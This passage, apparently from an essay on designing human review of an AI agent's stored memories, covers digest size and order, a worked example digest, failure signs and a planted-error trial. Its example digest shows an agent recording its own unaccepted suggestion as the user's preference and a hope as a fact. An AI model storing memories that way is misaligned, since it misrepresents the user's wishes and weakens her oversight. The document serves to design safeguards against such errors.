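Code reviewers face a similar risk when the author explains a change in advance. An article on CM Crossroads describes 2,500 code reviews at the technology company Cisco, in which reviewers found hardly any faults in code that its author had annotated beforehand. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had made reviewers less critical. A closer look at 300 of these reviews favoured the first explanation. But an agent can describe a memory fluently without rechecking it, so the description in a memory prompt could still make the reviewer less critical.

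"Later" should move the entry to the digest, where it stays held. The software shouldn't preselect "Approve" or assign it the same key as approval for shell commands, since users may then approve entries out of habit.

### How long a digest should be

Code review offers the most evidence on how much a person should review at once, but much of it is measured in lines of code, which can't be converted to a number of memories. Google's guidance, quoted in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, is that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large. CM Crossroads recommends a maximum of 400. In the Cisco reviews, the number of faults found per line dropped sharply above 200 lines, but the company that makes the review software did the analysis, and large changes may have contained more routine code.

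The number of changed files is a closer comparison, because a reviewer has to consider each file separately. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 proposed code changes that involved two or more files. With each additional file, the odds that any one file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%.

They also checked whether the next change to each file was part of a bug fix. It was for 35% of files in ten-file changes, and for about 60% of files in very small or very large changes. But the size of a change explained very little of the variation overall, and a file can need a bug fix for reasons unrelated to the earlier review, so these figures don't show that ten is the ideal number.

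An item's position in the list may matter as well. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review five files. They planted one fault in the first file and a different one in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the developers. Developers found one fault 61% of the time when it came first (34 of 56) and 36% when it came last (18 of 50). For the other fault, the rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

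Rahman and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that reviewers were 64% more likely to find faults in the first file. In the experiment itself, the odds of finding one of the two faults were 64% lower when that fault came last.

Participants also had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.1 for the last, yet most thought position had made no difference. If people can neglect the end of a list of five files, a digest should start with the entries that could do the most harm and show the others in random order.

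Ten entries is a sensible limit to start with. Reviewing them at 15 seconds each takes two and a half minutes, plus the time to open the list. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, MemoSync users approved, edited or otherwise changed memories about 25 times over four sessions, or about six times per session, without reporting a higher workload. If a session produces more than ten entries, the rest can go on a second page, marked as unreviewed. If this happens in most sessions, the agent is storing too much.

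### What to put in a digest

A digest should start with changes to existing entries and possible contradictions, showing the old and new text side by side. When a fact has changed, one entry can record both states. MemoryPlugin's *Memory Suggestions*, which describes a product that tidies stored memories, gives the example of changing "works at Google" to "worked at Google, now works at Stripe". Early versions of the product sometimes dropped details such as "since 2023" when merging entries, and a user could notice the omission only if she saw the originals.

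Each entry also needs a link to the exchange or exchanges it came from. In Liu and Zhao's sample of 400 memories, the sources the software attached were insufficient for 43% to 51% of entries, depending on the set of conversations. Among memories with sufficient sources, about a fifth depended on several passages together. If the software can't find the source, the digest should show that it is missing.

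The user should decide on each entry separately. The list should show which entries she hasn't decided on, and it shouldn't have a button that approves everything. She also needs to be able to undo a decision, including one that replaced or deleted an older entry. MemoryPlugin handles this by marking memories as deleted instead of erasing them, and recording which entry each was merged into. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates* shows developers how to build a list of pending writes with commands to approve, reject or roll back each one.

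Summaries of long conversations may need review too, because they determine what the agent can still use after the software removes the original messages. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a system that lets the user edit such a summary before saving it.

Here is a digest for the user whose agent summarises her meetings. It contains eight memories, two of which are bad:

| | Proposed memory | Change | Source |
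|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the month as a word in dates. | Contradicts "Write dates as month/day" | "London keeps misreading these dates. Write the month as a word from now on." |
| 2 | Priya leads the Acme account. Tom led it before. | Replaces "Tom leads the Acme account" | "Priya took over Acme from Tom this week." |
| 3 | In meeting summaries, give each action item an owner and a due date. | Adds to "Put action items in a separate section" | "From now on, add who's responsible and by when." |
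| 4 | Acme is moving to the annual plan in January. | New | Meeting notes: "Acme hopes to move to the annual plan in January if the board agrees." |
| 5 | The user finishes work at four on Fridays. | New | "I finish at four on Fridays, so I need it before then." |
| 6 | The user wants weekly overviews to begin with completed tasks. | New | The agent suggested this. Your next message asked when the Acme call was. |
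| 7 | The test results are in the archive folder. | New | The agent opened the results there at 14:32. |
| 8 | The customer's name is spelled Meyer. | New | "It's Meyer with a y." |

The fourth entry records a hope as a fact. Liu and Zhao found the same kind of error in a real memory, which stated that a woman was building a sports academy when, according to the conversation, she only aspired to. The user can catch the error here by comparing two short lines.

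The sixth entry records a suggestion from the agent that she never accepted. It sounds like something she might want, and it would seem well supported if the source column quoted only the suggestion. She can see the problem because the digest also describes what she said next.

Reading the list at 15 seconds per entry would take two minutes. For the first entry, she also has to confirm that the new date format replaces the old one, or the store will contain two contradictory instructions.

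### Unreviewed entries and signs of failure

In the mixed design, if the user hasn't reviewed a held memory after 30 days, the software can move it to a list of expired entries, from which she can restore it. Live entries she hasn't reviewed can stay in use with the label "unreviewed" and expire if the agent doesn't use them for a month. Under these rules, the software never treats a missing answer as approval.

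Once the system is running, the log can reveal several common failures:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Users approve nearly everything, usually in under two seconds | They aren't reading the entries | Send fewer prompts and make them look different from other permission requests |
| Digests stay unopened | The list arrives at a bad time or is too long | Show it under the agent's answer or before the next request, and shorten it |
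| The queue grows every week | The agent proposes more than users will review | Make the agent store less, and merge repeated proposals |
| Users turn approval off | The prompts are more trouble than they seem worth | Move low-risk entries to the digest |
| Rejected memories return | The agent finds the same information in an old conversation or file | Keep a list of rejections and check new proposals against it |

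Approval speed is more informative than approval rate. A high approval rate isn't a failure by itself, since most entries may be correct, but two seconds is too short to read and judge most of them. CM Crossroads applies the same reasoning to code, concluding that someone who reviews more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at them.

MemoryPlugin keeps a record of rejected suggestions so that it doesn't make them again, but users can change their minds. If a user rejects a memory about bullet points in March and explicitly asks for bullet points in June, the agent should be able to propose the memory again.

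### A trial with planted errors

Logs record whether people open and answer requests, but not how many bad memories they catch. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues found that code files that later needed a bug fix had received slightly more review comments than other files, so a comment did not guarantee that the reviewer had found the fault.

One way to measure detection is to plant errors and count how many of them reviewers catch. Fregnan and colleagues did this, and *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) describes another experiment in which the researchers put three faults into about 100 lines of code across seven files. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler version in their questionnaire, disguising an attention check as a memory entry so that anyone who rated the entries without reading them would fail it.

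For a trial with agent memories, the easiest way to make a false entry is to alter a genuine one. "User prefers bullet points in meeting summaries" can become "user prefers bullet points", or a plan can be restated as a fact. The errors should concern harmless matters, and two people should check each one against its source to confirm that it is clearly wrong. Both designs should be tested with errors from the same pool, so that neither has easier errors to catch.

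The software assigns users at random to per-write prompts or a digest. Everything else is the same for both groups, including the information shown with each entry and whether memories are live or held. The planted entries look normal on screen, but the software discards them even if the user approves them. Developers should test this on an empty store before the trial starts.

Users should agree to the trial in advance and know that some entries may be tests, but not which ones or when. This will probably make both groups more careful than usual, so the measured rates may be too high. Afterwards, the researchers should show users which entries were planted. Fregnan and colleagues did this with the faults they had planted, and asked participants why they thought they had missed them.

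Planted errors should be rare, because people search more carefully when they expect to find something. A user with five sessions a week and 12 writes per session gets 240 entries in four weeks. If 5% of these are bad, planting one error a week raises the share of bad entries only to 6.6%.

The trial needs four measures:

- **Detection rate:** calculated from the planted errors, with those in unopened digests and unanswered prompts counted as missed.
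- **Good memories rejected:** the share of genuine, correct entries that users turn down. Without this measure, someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score.
- **Seconds spent:** the time from the moment the user opens or notices a request to her decision, including the time it takes to open a digest.
- **Resumption lag:** measured up to the first click or keystroke in the program she was using before the review. The software needs to record only the times, not what she typed.

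The number of planted errors depends on the difference that the trial should be able to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the expected detection rates and p̄ is their average, each design needs

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Each design needs 121 planted errors to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 15% from one of 30% at the usual 5% significance level. Smaller differences require many more errors, such as 356 per design to distinguish 30% from 40%.

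The formula assumes that answers are independent, which is true only if each user sees a single planted error, because someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the next. If each user sees m errors, the required number of errors increases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how similar one person's answers are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Nobody seems to have measured ρ for memory review. With four errors per user, each design needs 194 errors and 49 users if ρ is 0.2, or 303 errors and 76 users if ρ is 0.5.

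The analysis also has to account for differences between people and between scenarios. The statistical model in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* does this, because treating all 960 decisions as independent would make the results look more precise than they are.

A team of ten can't run a comparison on this scale, but it can test its current design by planting two errors for each person. If the team approves all 20 errors, its true detection rate is probably below 14%, though that limit is somewhat higher if each person's two answers are closely related. Review alone would then be too weak a safeguard for memories that could lead to a payment or a leak.
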